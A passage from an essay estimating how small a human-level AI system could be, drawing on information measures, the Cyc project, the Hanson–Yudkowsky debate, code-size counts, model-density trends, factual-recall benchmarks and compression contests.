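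However, the area depends on how the network learns as well as on what it has learned. A poorly chosen learning rate could make the loss fall more slowly and enlarge the area, even if the final network were no better. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) therefore treats the information a network absorbs as relative to the learning algorithm. Researchers also often retrain only after each block of data to save computing time, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains, and this makes the curve coarser. The estimate is much better than the file size, but it doesn't prove how much information the weights contain.

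### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this approach into a general measure of how much there is to learn in a set of data. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The first term is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), which is the number of bits of structure that an observer with that much computing power should learn. The second term is the part that still looks random to the observer.

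A record of fair coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every record the same probability, and longer programs don't predict the tosses any better. The output of a good pseudorandom generator also has almost none, in line with Fortnow's result. A typical dataset has some structure, but Finzi and colleagues find that the structured part is orders of magnitude smaller than the random part.

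The time limit makes epiplexity more relevant to a working machine than Kolmogorov complexity is. AlphaZero's weights have a low Kolmogorov complexity, but a player without time to repeat the training has to store the knowledge that training produced, which epiplexity is designed to count. Similarly, in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, an observer with enough time can predict the grid by applying the rules at every step. An observer with less time may do better by learning how the larger patterns move and collide, which can take more information than the rules. A fast and useful model of the world could therefore be larger than the shortest program that generates the world.

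Nobody can search all programs within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. Their simpler estimate is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss, using the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total description for a given amount of computation. Their stricter method, requential coding, trains a "student" network on examples generated by a trained "teacher" network. Sending each example takes a number of bits roughly equal to the difference between the two networks' predictions, so the total is the length of an actual code for the student. The simpler estimate is usually larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

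Both estimates could be too high, since a better program might need fewer bits. Large values of epiplexity are also hard to prove. The paper's strongest existence result shows only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length, and it relies on an unproved cryptographic assumption. Epiplexity is a better definition of learned content than anything based on file size, but it doesn't yet give a minimum size for a human-level machine.

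### Converting human knowledge into parameters

At 2 bits per parameter, a network would need 5 × 10⁸ parameters to store the 10⁹ bits that Landauer estimated for one person's memory. It would need about 5 × 10¹⁶ parameters to store everything that anyone knows, a rough total of 10¹⁷ bits that assumes about 1 per cent of each person's knowledge is unshared. The table applies the same conversion to the other estimates of human knowledge.

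| Knowledge | Bits | Parameters | File at 16 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The English language | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 6 × 10⁶ | 12.5 MB |
| One person, on Landauer's estimate | 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁸ | 1,000 MB |
| One person, on the highest estimate | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 32,000 MB |
| The expertise of every occupation | 1.4 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 million MB |
| Everything that anyone knows | 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 100 billion MB |

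If Fortnow's figure of about a trillion weights is right, the largest current models already have enough to store the expertise of every occupation. They would need about 50,000 times as many to store everything that anyone knows.

The conversion treats a bit of human memory as equal to a bit in a network. This is fairly reasonable, because Landauer measured how much better people guess after seeing something, and the network experiments measure how much better a network predicts. The table, like Landauer's estimate, leaves out motor skills and much of perception.

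It also assumes that the network sees each fact about 1,000 times in clean text and uses all its capacity for facts. If the network saw each fact only 100 times, it would need 10⁹ parameters to store one person's knowledge, instead of 5 × 10⁸. If seven-eighths of the text were also useless, it would need about 2 × 10¹⁰ parameters. At the random-string rate of 3.6 bits per parameter, 2.8 × 10⁸ would be enough. Language and reasoning also need parameters, and nobody has measured how many. Tests of factual recall in released models are a separate check on these laboratory figures.

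These parameter counts are not lower bounds on the size of a machine. An ordinary database can store 10⁹ bits in about 125 MB, an eighth of the size of the 16-bit network, and a machine that can look facts up needs to store far fewer of them in its weights. A network is worth the extra space when knowledge has to be available immediately or combined in new ways.

The figure for everyone's knowledge is much less reliable than the one for a single person. The largest network in the biography experiments had about 500 million parameters, so applying the same rate to 5 × 10¹⁶ parameters extrapolates it by a factor of 100 million. Most of that knowledge is also private and doesn't appear in any text, let alone a thousand times.

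## How much source code AI systems have needed

A programmer may need only a few seconds to make a network ten times larger, because the number of layers is usually a single setting and training determines the values of the new parameters. A large parameter count is therefore weak evidence of how much code people have to write. Researchers have disagreed widely about how much source code a human-level machine would need.

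### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, which they called "FOOM". They also disagreed about how much knowledge people would have to build in by hand. Hanson defended Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common sense as logical statements, in his post "I Heart CYC", which is quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Lenat had earlier written EURISKO, a program that searched for new rules of thumb, and concluded from it that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible. On this view, people would have to write knowledge into a machine until it knew enough to read, ask questions and learn for itself.

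Yudkowsky expected human-level AI to have a compact design, in which insights about algorithms would matter far more than stored facts. He guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996.

The size of the program seemed to affect how suddenly AI would advance. A single team might pull far ahead if the program was short. But companies that had to write gigabytes of material would probably trade parts with each other, so abilities would rise across the whole economy.

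Steven Byrnes has replied that AI could develop suddenly or gradually, whether it depends mostly on its design or on learned content. A machine that depends mostly on its design could arrive suddenly if it doesn't work until every piece is in place, or gradually if each piece helps a little. One that depends mostly on learned content could advance suddenly by absorbing 50 million books and 100,000 years of video in a day, or slowly if the fastest supercomputers could barely run it. Byrnes is right that size alone doesn't settle how fast AI would develop. He suggests asking how many hours programmers spend adding knowledge and skills for particular fields, which is closer to what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

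### Cyc

Cyc is the largest test of hand-written knowledge. Lenat started it in 1984 and predicted that, once it had enough knowledge, it would learn by reading and doing its own experiments. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-written statements. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, put the project's totals at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

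| | By 1995 | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 100 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Statements | 1 million | 30 million |
| Statements per person-year | 10,000 | 15,000 |

The figures in the last row rose by only half in thirty years, even though the team had built tools that used Cyc's existing knowledge to help people add more. If Cyc had begun to learn for itself, they should have risen far more.

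*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the team decided what to write. They looked through random texts for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. For example, if someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", the word "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. A reader needs to know that horses have heads and barns have roofs, so the team had to write this down in formal logic. They then made each statement as general as possible, such as "animals have heads", and added related ones, such as that anything with a head normally has only one.

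Cyc's team did functional compression by hand when they replaced many specific rules with a general one. Cyc would have needed on the order of a hundred million separate rules to distinguish every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, such as a moose and a mouse. Instead, the team had it use the biological classification of species and added one rule: assume that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other.

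At 2,000 working hours a year, each statement still took about eight minutes and cost nearly $7. The information content is harder to estimate. "People love their children" uses four terms in Cyc's logic (person, parent, loves and "is a"). Picking each term from the 100,000 concepts Cyc had in 1995 takes about 17 bits, so the four take about 68 bits, and their arrangement takes some more. If each statement holds roughly 100 bits, Cyc would hold 3 billion bits, or 375 MB. The team would have written about 0.2 bits per second of work, a tenth of the rate at which Landauer thought people retain what they read.

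By this estimate, Cyc holds three times as much information as Landauer attributed to one person's memory, but not the right mix of information. Lenat and Marcus doubt that even English can express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, and a person's memory includes a lot of such knowledge. Still, the estimate makes it hard to argue that Cyc failed only because it was too small.

Cost alone would not have ruled out a much larger version of Cyc either. Writing down the expertise of every occupation, estimated earlier at roughly 180,000 MB, would take about 14 billion statements. At Cyc's rate, that would require nearly a million person-years and just under $100 billion, which a rich country could afford. But the Cyc team found that larger groups generally got less done in total because their work became less coherent, so the real cost would probably be much higher.

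The reasoning part of Cyc also grew, because a short general method wasn't enough for this design. One general theorem prover could in principle draw every conclusion from the statements, but it was far too slow, so the team wrote separate programs for common kinds of problem, such as solving quadratic equations or finding out whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc had 20 of these programs in 1989 and now has more than 1,100. The team switched off the general prover about ten years before the 2023 paper, after Lenat noticed that it had run out of time on over a million queries in a row.

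Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies, though Cyc first needed new medical information. Cyc can also show every step of its reasoning, which is useful when mistakes have serious consequences. But Liu concludes that it failed as an attempt at general intelligence, and according to the blog post on the debate, machine learning has surpassed it at basically everything. By 2011 Hanson himself acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, the wrong kind of content, or content in the wrong format.

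Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, though one of his reasons now looks weak. He proposed replacing all the English names in an AI with random symbols to see what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with little more than counting. But language models receive words as arbitrary numbers and have learned a great deal from the relations between them. Cyc more likely failed because explicit statements leave out most of what makes knowledge usable, such as how strongly to expect something and which of a thousand relevant facts matters most. Training can adjust all of this in small steps without anyone having to notice it first, as a person writing logic must.

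### Short programs with large weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a network that learns to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines of code to define. At 25 bytes a line, the rate in Kurzweil's estimate, that is less than 2.5 KB. The trained network's millions of weights contain what it has learned about the objects. Lillicrap and Kording argue that scientists understand the code well but hardly understand the weights, and that neuroscientists should therefore study how brains develop and learn before they try to explain the finished connections.

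AlphaZero's source code was also much smaller than its trained network. Its programmers supplied the rules of each game, a network, a search through possible moves, and a procedure that trains the network on games against itself. Lillicrap and Kording estimated that the code for a strong Go program would fill a few computer screens. Five screens of 50 lines each would take up about 6 KB. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, loosely estimated AlphaZero's weights at 300 MB, nearly 50,000 times as much.

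Lillicrap and Kording expect learned content of this kind to resist compression. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 games are possible. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. However many rules a player knows, the rest contain a lot of useful information, and centuries of instruction books haven't fully explained how to play well. General knowledge is even harder to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, and they know many such things about each of roughly 30,000 kinds of object.

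Given enough time, AlphaZero's short code can regenerate the system's stored skill at Go. But facts about balloons and the neighbours' names have to come from outside the code.

### Two readings of AlphaGo Zero

The dispute resumed in 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and had started by studying games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no human games, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side, arguing that the program improved when its designers discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and that it needed no market of companies supplying specialised parts.

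Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple and general tool. Computer science already had several that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and none had come close to human-level AI. In his experience, programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing the complexity is most of the work. He thought the best evidence would come from systems with very broad abilities, like the human brain, and that a program for one game provided little evidence either way.

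That was a fair answer in 2017, but language models have since weakened it. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both combined a simple standard design with a lot of computing power, and unlike a Go program, they beat many specialised programs at a wide range of tasks.

Language models don't fully support Yudkowsky either, because they get their breadth from text that people wrote. AlphaGo Zero didn't need human knowledge because Go has complete rules and a clear winner. In 2011 Hanson predicted that the abilities of future AI would come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources", which describes a language model quite well. He was wrong that people would have to enter so much of the content by hand. The blog post that scores the debate likewise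 gives clear wins to Yudkowsky on Cyc and to Hanson on the importance of computing power.

### What to count

A count such as 100 lines leaves out nearly everything the program relies on. Which parts to include depends on the purpose of the count.

The code for a network is short because it uses a library such as PyTorch to multiply large tables of numbers and calculate how to change each weight. Some researchers would count the library because it performs much of the computation, while Byrnes would leave it out. A sensible compromise is to count only the functions that the network uses. Most of a large library serves other purposes or makes the same calculations run fast on different chips, and a programmer could write slow versions of the necessary functions in little code.

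**Compilers and chips.** A compiler turns source code into instructions for a chip, whether the program is an AI, a spreadsheet or a game. It is part of the programming language, like the translator between two languages in Kolmogorov complexity. A chip's design also contains nothing specific to intelligence, and a slower general-purpose computer could run the same program. But the human genome has to describe the brain's hardware, so a comparison that leaves out the chip should also leave out the DNA for building a working nerve cell.

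**Data preparation.** Before training a language model, developers write programs that collect text, remove duplicates and filter out junk. These programs count as source code because people write them for the machine, but the text itself counts as experience.

**Training environments.** Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can grade, such as fixing a broken program so that it passes its tests. These tasks are the hardest part to classify. They resemble school exercises, which nobody counts as inherited information, but if people have to write them specially for each skill, the work resembles Cyc. If a machine needed separate environments for each of 10,000 occupations, Hanson would be partly right about hand-built content.

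**Tools for agents.** An agent is an AI model that can take actions, such as sending email, through other software. *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects* compares two programs that connect models to such software. OpenClaw has about half a million lines of code, most of them written by AI. NanoClaw has about 500, because the model adds each connection when a user wants it. A capable model can write most of the missing code, so NanoClaw's length is closer than OpenClaw's to the conditional complexity of the tools, which is the least code they need given the model.

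The table adds up these parts for a hypothetical system, assuming 25 bytes per line of code. The first figure is Lillicrap and Kording's upper limit for a simple network, and the figure for agent tools is OpenClaw's. The others are round guesses, and the one for environments assumes 500 lines for each of 10,000 occupations.

| Part | Lines | Running total | Size so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and learning rule | 100 | 100 | 0.0025 MB |
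| Program for training on many chips | 20,000 | 20,100 | 0.5 MB |
| Data preparation | 30,000 | 50,100 | 1.3 MB |
| Tools for agents | 500,000 | 550,100 | 14 MB |
| Training environments | 5,000,000 | 5,550,100 | 139 MB |
| Whole libraries | 3,000,000 | 8,550,100 | 214 MB |
| Compilers and operating system | 30,000,000 | 38,550,100 | 964 MB |

The last total is nearly 400,000 times the first, although all the totals are for the same machine. Replacing OpenClaw's tools with NanoClaw's would remove about 12 MB. Counting only the necessary library functions would remove most of another 75 MB. Ordinary compression would also shrink all the sizes several-fold.

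The best total to compare with the genome includes the first three parts and the library functions they use. Here that comes to a megabyte or two, far below the 76 MB of DNA that selection appears to conserve. For Byrnes's question about programmers' hours, the total should include the environments and any tools that people wrote themselves, but not compilers that already existed. The environments make up most of that total in this example, so the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky would depend on how many environments a machine needs.

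### Carmack's forecast

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, has predicted that artificial general intelligence will take "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions of lines of code" (quoted in Clark 2022, *The code for AGI will be simple*). He added that one person could conceivably write the code, unlike that of a new web browser or operating system.

At 25 bytes a line, 10,000 to 100,000 lines take up 0.25 to 2.5 MB. This is 10 to 100 times smaller than Kurzweil's million lines, but within the 0.1 to 12 MB that Smith's method gives for a whole person. A programmer who finished 50 lines every working day would need about four years to write 50,000.

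The code that defines and trains a modern network can fit easily within Carmack's range, and so can NanoClaw. OpenClaw is at least five times too long, but AI wrote most of it, and NanoClaw shows that much of that length is avoidable. Libraries and operating systems would exceed the limit, but Carmack presumably didn't mean to include them, because he contrasts his program with an operating system and any program he wrote would run on one. Training environments are again the difficult case, because one person couldn't write thousands of them by hand.

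If some system in use in 2026 already counts as human-level, its code is enough for human-level AI, and Carmack was right unless the total should include the environments. If none does, the missing abilities could come from more training with the same program or from a better learning rule that adds a few hundred lines, neither of which would contradict his forecast. The forecast would be wrong if progress required a large body of hand-written skills for particular fields, and present line counts can't rule that out.

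The first human-level system might also have much more code than it needs. One reader of the blog post on the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate argues that the first system to reach a new level of ability often contains many hacks, which people remove from later versions as they understand the problem better. So even if Carmack is wrong about the first such program, he could be right about one written a few years later.

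## How small a capable model can be made

Working models give the most direct upper bounds on size. The largest open-weight models in 2026, whose weights anyone can download, have a trillion parameters or more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion and Kimi K2.6 at about 1 trillion. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro would take 3.2 million MB, about 800 times the highest estimate of one person's conscious knowledge.

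Much of that size is probably unnecessary for reasoning. Li writes that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school and university subjects. It is less clear whether smaller models will catch up like this on everything large models can do.

### The Densing Law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures how fast small models catch up with larger ones. It defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores, divided by the number the model has. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

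Nobody has reference models of every size, so the researchers estimated the sizes from two curves:

1. They trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve that predicts a model's loss on the test answers from its size and the amount of text it has read.
2. They used larger, fully trained models to fit a second curve, which converts the loss into a test score.
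3. For each of 29 open-weight models, they worked backwards from its score to the size of the matching reference model, assuming that the reference model had read a trillion tokens.

The tests covered general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Meta's first Llama model, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The record density doubled about every 95 days. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports a doubling time of 3.5 months from a later version of the study, which included 51 models released up to April 2025.

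The law doesn't account for the computing power used in training. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise to more and better training text. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Since they always compare a model with a reference model trained on one trillion, any gain from training on more text counts as higher density. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), Sturb and LawrenceC, two writers on the forum LessWrong, ask whether the trend might simply come from developers using ever more computing power to train small models. That is a fair objection to treating the law as a measure of better algorithms, but it matters less here because this section is about how small a capable model can be, not how much computing power it takes to train.

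Other gaps matter more. Developers sometimes train on material that resembles the tests, which raises scores without making a model more capable in general. The curves are also extrapolated to models hundreds of times larger than any reference model. And the law doesn't count the computation a model uses when it writes out pages of reasoning before answering, although Xiao and colleagues suggest counting it in future.

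The trend can't continue for long in any case. If the number of parameters needed to match a given model kept halving every 3.5 months, it would fall by a factor of about 140,000 in five years, and 11 million parameters would be enough to match DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 2 bits per parameter, knowledge of the English language alone would take up more than half of them.

### Questions about obscure facts

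Li wrote a test of obscure facts and used it to estimate the sizes of models whose developers keep them secret. The method assumes that the number of parameters needed to store a given set of such facts doesn't shrink, because a model can't work out when a particular bridge opened and has to store the year.

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. The AI model GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. Harder ones came from the Wikidata database and from records of computer scientists, and ask for facts such as a museum's founding year, or a researcher's field and one of their papers. A question's tier depends on which of six "landmark" models of increasing size answer it correctly. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7.6 billion doesn't.

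After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li compared the scores and sizes of 93 open-weight models, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). Some of this close fit comes from the design, because Li sorted the questions into tiers by which sizes of model could answer them.

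The line also gives a rough estimate of a model's size from its score. The 90 per cent prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times as much. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The method also underestimates the size of models that refuse to answer when unsure, because a refusal scores zero.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the total number of parameters predicted the scores better than the number in use, with an R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41. This agrees with the laboratory finding that storage capacity depends mostly on the total. But Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the numbers in use fall within a narrow range, mostly 10 to 40 billion, which lowers their R². The typical prediction error was only about 13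 per cent larger with the number in use than with the total.

Letting a model reason at length before answering raised scores by an average of only 2.3 points and did not help with the most obscure facts. Even for the best-known places and institutions in the test, models gave the right name 73 per cent of the time but the right founding year only 47 per cent of the time, probably because most texts that mention a famous museum don't say when it opened.

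### How reliable the study is

The first version of the study, from April 2026, had serious faults. Li, its only author, said in a reply to Sturb and LawrenceC that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, without any review. The two critics had repeated the analysis and found that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The code also raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't, and this helped small models that guessed wrongly.

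Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li's revised version, which removes the penalty for wrong answers, gives the 4.7 trillion above. These three defensible methods give estimates that differ by up to a factor of six, so the study can't be used to determine the size of any particular closed model.

Li found that models of the same size have come to know little or no more over time, and this result held up much better. The test covered 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 percentage points to its score, so if capability per parameter doubled every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size should rise by 1.29 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to +0.33). Sturb and LawrenceC checked the equivalent result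 in the first version, and it stayed close to zero when they allowed for differences between developers, left out the landmark models or changed the scoring.

Published scores on other tests show the same contrast. The table gives the monthly gain for open-weight models of a fixed size.

| Test | Content | Models | Gain per month, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 30 | 1.99 |
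| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions in many subjects | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's test | Obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

### Whether skills compress and facts don't

Li concludes that skills such as reasoning compress into fewer parameters as methods improve, while obscure facts don't compress at all. The contrast in the table is large enough to make the claim about skills believable, although developers reported the reasoning gains themselves, and some of those gains probably come from preparing for the tests.

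The data don't fully support the second half. At the top of the confidence interval, 0.0033 a month, factual knowledge per parameter would still double about every 14 months. That is four times slower than the Densing Law, but still a substantial improvement. Newer open models may also refuse more questions than older ones, as newer closed models do, which would hide some of the improvement.

A flat trend could also have a cause other than a physical limit. One commenter on the critics' post doubted that training on very obscure facts is as worthwhile for developers as training on text that teaches skills. If the commenter is right, models may have room for more facts than they hold, and a developer who cared about museums could fit more facts about them into the same network.

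There is a limit to how compactly a fact can be stored, as there was for the invented biographies. A year picked from about 500 plausible ones takes 9 bits, however good the training is. But at that rate, the answers to all 1,400 questions would fit in about 1.6 KB. The test measures size only because its questions sample an enormous number of similar facts, which developers include in training without choosing each one. A machine that didn't need those facts could be smaller, because it could do without the parameters that store them.

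So Li's evidence supports separate size estimates for skills and facts. It doesn't show how few parameters the skills need, because we can't tell from rising scores on reasoning tests when the scores will stop improving.

### Recall of scholarly references

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, May 2026) tested recall in a different way and reached similar conclusions about size. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether each of the 8,913 references existed and had correct details, such as title, authors and year, and an AI model judged whether it was relevant. One of the researchers co-founded the service, but other members of the team tested it against human reviewers and found that it never passed an invented reference as real.

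For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the quality of the references roughly followed the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The table shows what the formula predicts for climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and for preventing rural pupils from dropping out of school, with 32.

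| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

By this formula, ten times as many works on a topic improve recall about as much as doubling the model's size. Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the models they tested, but their conclusion that a model should look up very rare facts is sensible.

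Size and topic together explain only 60 per cent of the variation. Models with the same number of parameters but different training differed in quality by up to 0.23, so training affects how many facts a network of a given size can recall. This is another reason to doubt that factual recall per parameter has reached a limit. The study doesn't compare models over time, though, so it can't confirm or refute Li's flat trend.

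### Shrinking the weights

Engineers can also shrink a model after training it. The safest way is lossless compression of the weights, which leaves every answer unchanged. A common 16-bit format uses 1 bit for a number's sign, 8 for its exponent (the power of two that sets its rough size) and 7 for its remaining digits. Trained weights cluster around zero in something like a bell curve, so a few exponents are much more common than the rest. For an exact bell curve, the exponents have an entropy of about 2.5 bits. Giving the common exponents shorter codes therefore reduces each weight to about 10.5 bits, which makes the model about a third smaller. The signs and remaining digits look almost random, so a better code would shrink it little further.

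Rounding the weights to fewer bits saves more space but changes their values. In the biography experiments, rounding from 16 bits to 8 hardly affected the stored facts, but rounding to 4 lost most of them. Methods that adjust the network during rounding may preserve more facts at 4 bits.

Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least. If a network still works with a tenth of its weights, the file must store those weights and record which ones they are. Recording their positions takes about 0.47 bits per original weight, the same as recording a toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. If each weight takes 8 bits, the total after pruning is 1.27 bits per original weight, so the file shrinks about sixfold. Removing whole neurons avoids most of this overhead but gives less choice about what to cut.

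All these methods shrink one particular network, usually by less than a factor of ten. Training a new, smaller network can reduce the size much further, because the new network doesn't have to resemble the old one internally.

### Small models taught by large ones

In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". The teacher supplies a probability for every possible next word, whereas ordinary training text shows only which word came next. From the single sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the student can therefore learn that "Canberra" is right, that "Sydney" is a plausible mistake and that "banana" makes no sense.

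If small models need large ones as teachers, their size might understate what it takes to make them. The student's size still sets an upper bound on how large a capable model has to be, because the student runs without its teacher. The teacher matters for the separate question of whether anyone could have made the small model without first making a large one.

At least up to 2024, the evidence is mixed on whether pruning or distilling a large model produces an unusually compact one. Xiao and colleagues compared several pruned or distilled models with the larger models they came from. Only one, Google's Gemma-2-9B, had a higher capability density than its original. The others had lost more ability than their smaller size would justify, possibly because their developers hadn't trained them for long enough.

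In the discussion under Sturb and LawrenceC's post, one commenter argued that a distilled model and an ordinary model of the same size should end up knowing about the same amount if the ordinary one trains for long enough, because they have the same capacity. Others replied that a teacher gives far more information per example, especially when it corrects the student's own attempts. These points can both be true, in which case a teacher makes a good small model easier to find but doesn't raise the limit on how good a model of that size can be.

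That isn't certain, because some good small models may be practically impossible to find from raw examples, as in Fortnow's case of the hidden cipher key. A fair experiment would train two small networks of the same design, one with a teacher and one without, and give the second all the computing power used to make the teacher. It would be hard to keep the second free of indirect teaching. Li found that Llama 3.1 70B gives the same wrong answers to obscure questions as several other companies' models, probably because many developers used Llama to generate training text.

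### Contests that count the program

In the Hutter Prize, funded by Marcus Hutter, who proposed AIXI, entrants compress the first 1,000 MB of a copy of English Wikipedia, with limits on memory and running time. The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that restores it, because otherwise an entrant could put the whole text inside the program. The winning total in 2024 was about 111 MB. Matt Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark uses the same text without the memory and time limits, and a neural-network compressor had reached about 107 MB there by 2023.

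The leading programs start with little knowledge and learn from the text they have already decompressed, as in prequential coding. The total size therefore includes the learning program and the information in the text that it failed to predict. This total is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of that piece of Wikipedia.

In 2026, OpenAI ran a contest called Parameter Golf from 18 March to 30 April. Entrants had to fit a language model's weights and training code into 16 MB and train the model within ten minutes on eight H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?* explains that training text did not count toward the limit unless entrants wanted to consult it during the test.

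The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of web text it hadn't seen. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyses 2,037 submissions. CodeSOTA's *OpenAI Parameter Golf* lists scores of 1.2244 for OpenAI's starting model and 1.0565 for the best entry, an improvement of about 14 per cent within the same 16 MB. At the best entry's rate, 1,000 MB of similar text would compress to about 132 MB, or 148 MB including the model.

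None of these totals measures the minimum size of a mind. The Hutter Prize total depends on the length of the text, so compressing twice as much Wikipedia with the same program would produce a larger number. Most of the total also encodes details that no amount of intelligence could predict, such as the population of a particular village.

A score per byte avoids the first problem, but mistakes that matter barely change it. At about 1 bit per byte, a 1,000-byte account of a trial takes about 1,000 bits to encode, and correctly predicting whether the last word is "guilty" or "innocent" might save one of them. A model that can infer the verdict from the argument might therefore score barely better than one that can only guess.

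People betting on the next letter needed about 1.3 bits per letter, while the best 16 MB model needed 1.06 bits per byte, and a byte of English usually holds one letter. The model's lower figure doesn't prove that it predicts text better, because the texts were different and betting is an awkward way for people to show what they expect. But even with that score, a model of this kind is clearly nowhere near a human mind. The cake recipe that opens the blog post *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM* calls for "an infinite wooden cake" and was apparently written by such a model.

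### A core of a billion parameters

If skills compress and obscure facts don't, it makes sense to store them separately. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has proposed a "cognitive core", a model of about a billion parameters that would be able to reason but would look up most facts externally. It would take up about 2,000 MB at 16 bits per parameter, or 1,000 MB at 8 bits.

A billion parameters is enough storage for this. At 2 bits each, they can hold 250 MB of well-rehearsed facts, twice Landauer's estimate of one person's memory. Everything an 18-year-old might have retained would take up at most 95 MB, or 38 per cent of that capacity, and a core could leave out the private memories. The remaining capacity would be available for reasoning. Nobody has measured how much capacity reasoning needs, but the looped networks suggest that extra computing time can replace some of it.

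The core would still need some knowledge of its own. A doctor who has never heard that two drugs can interact won't think to look it up, and someone who doesn't know what a kidney does won't understand an answer that involves kidneys. Looking things up works best for details that the core can identify as missing, like the exact dose. The core has to store the general knowledge that helps it detect a problem, choose a search and judge the result.

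The core must also detect when it lacks the knowledge to answer a question, and some small models are very bad at this. Smith and colleagues could verify only 22 of the 215 scholarly references that the billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model gave on request. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed to answer Li's hardest questions correctly, 89 to 97 per cent of their responses were wrong answers rather than some form of "I don't know".

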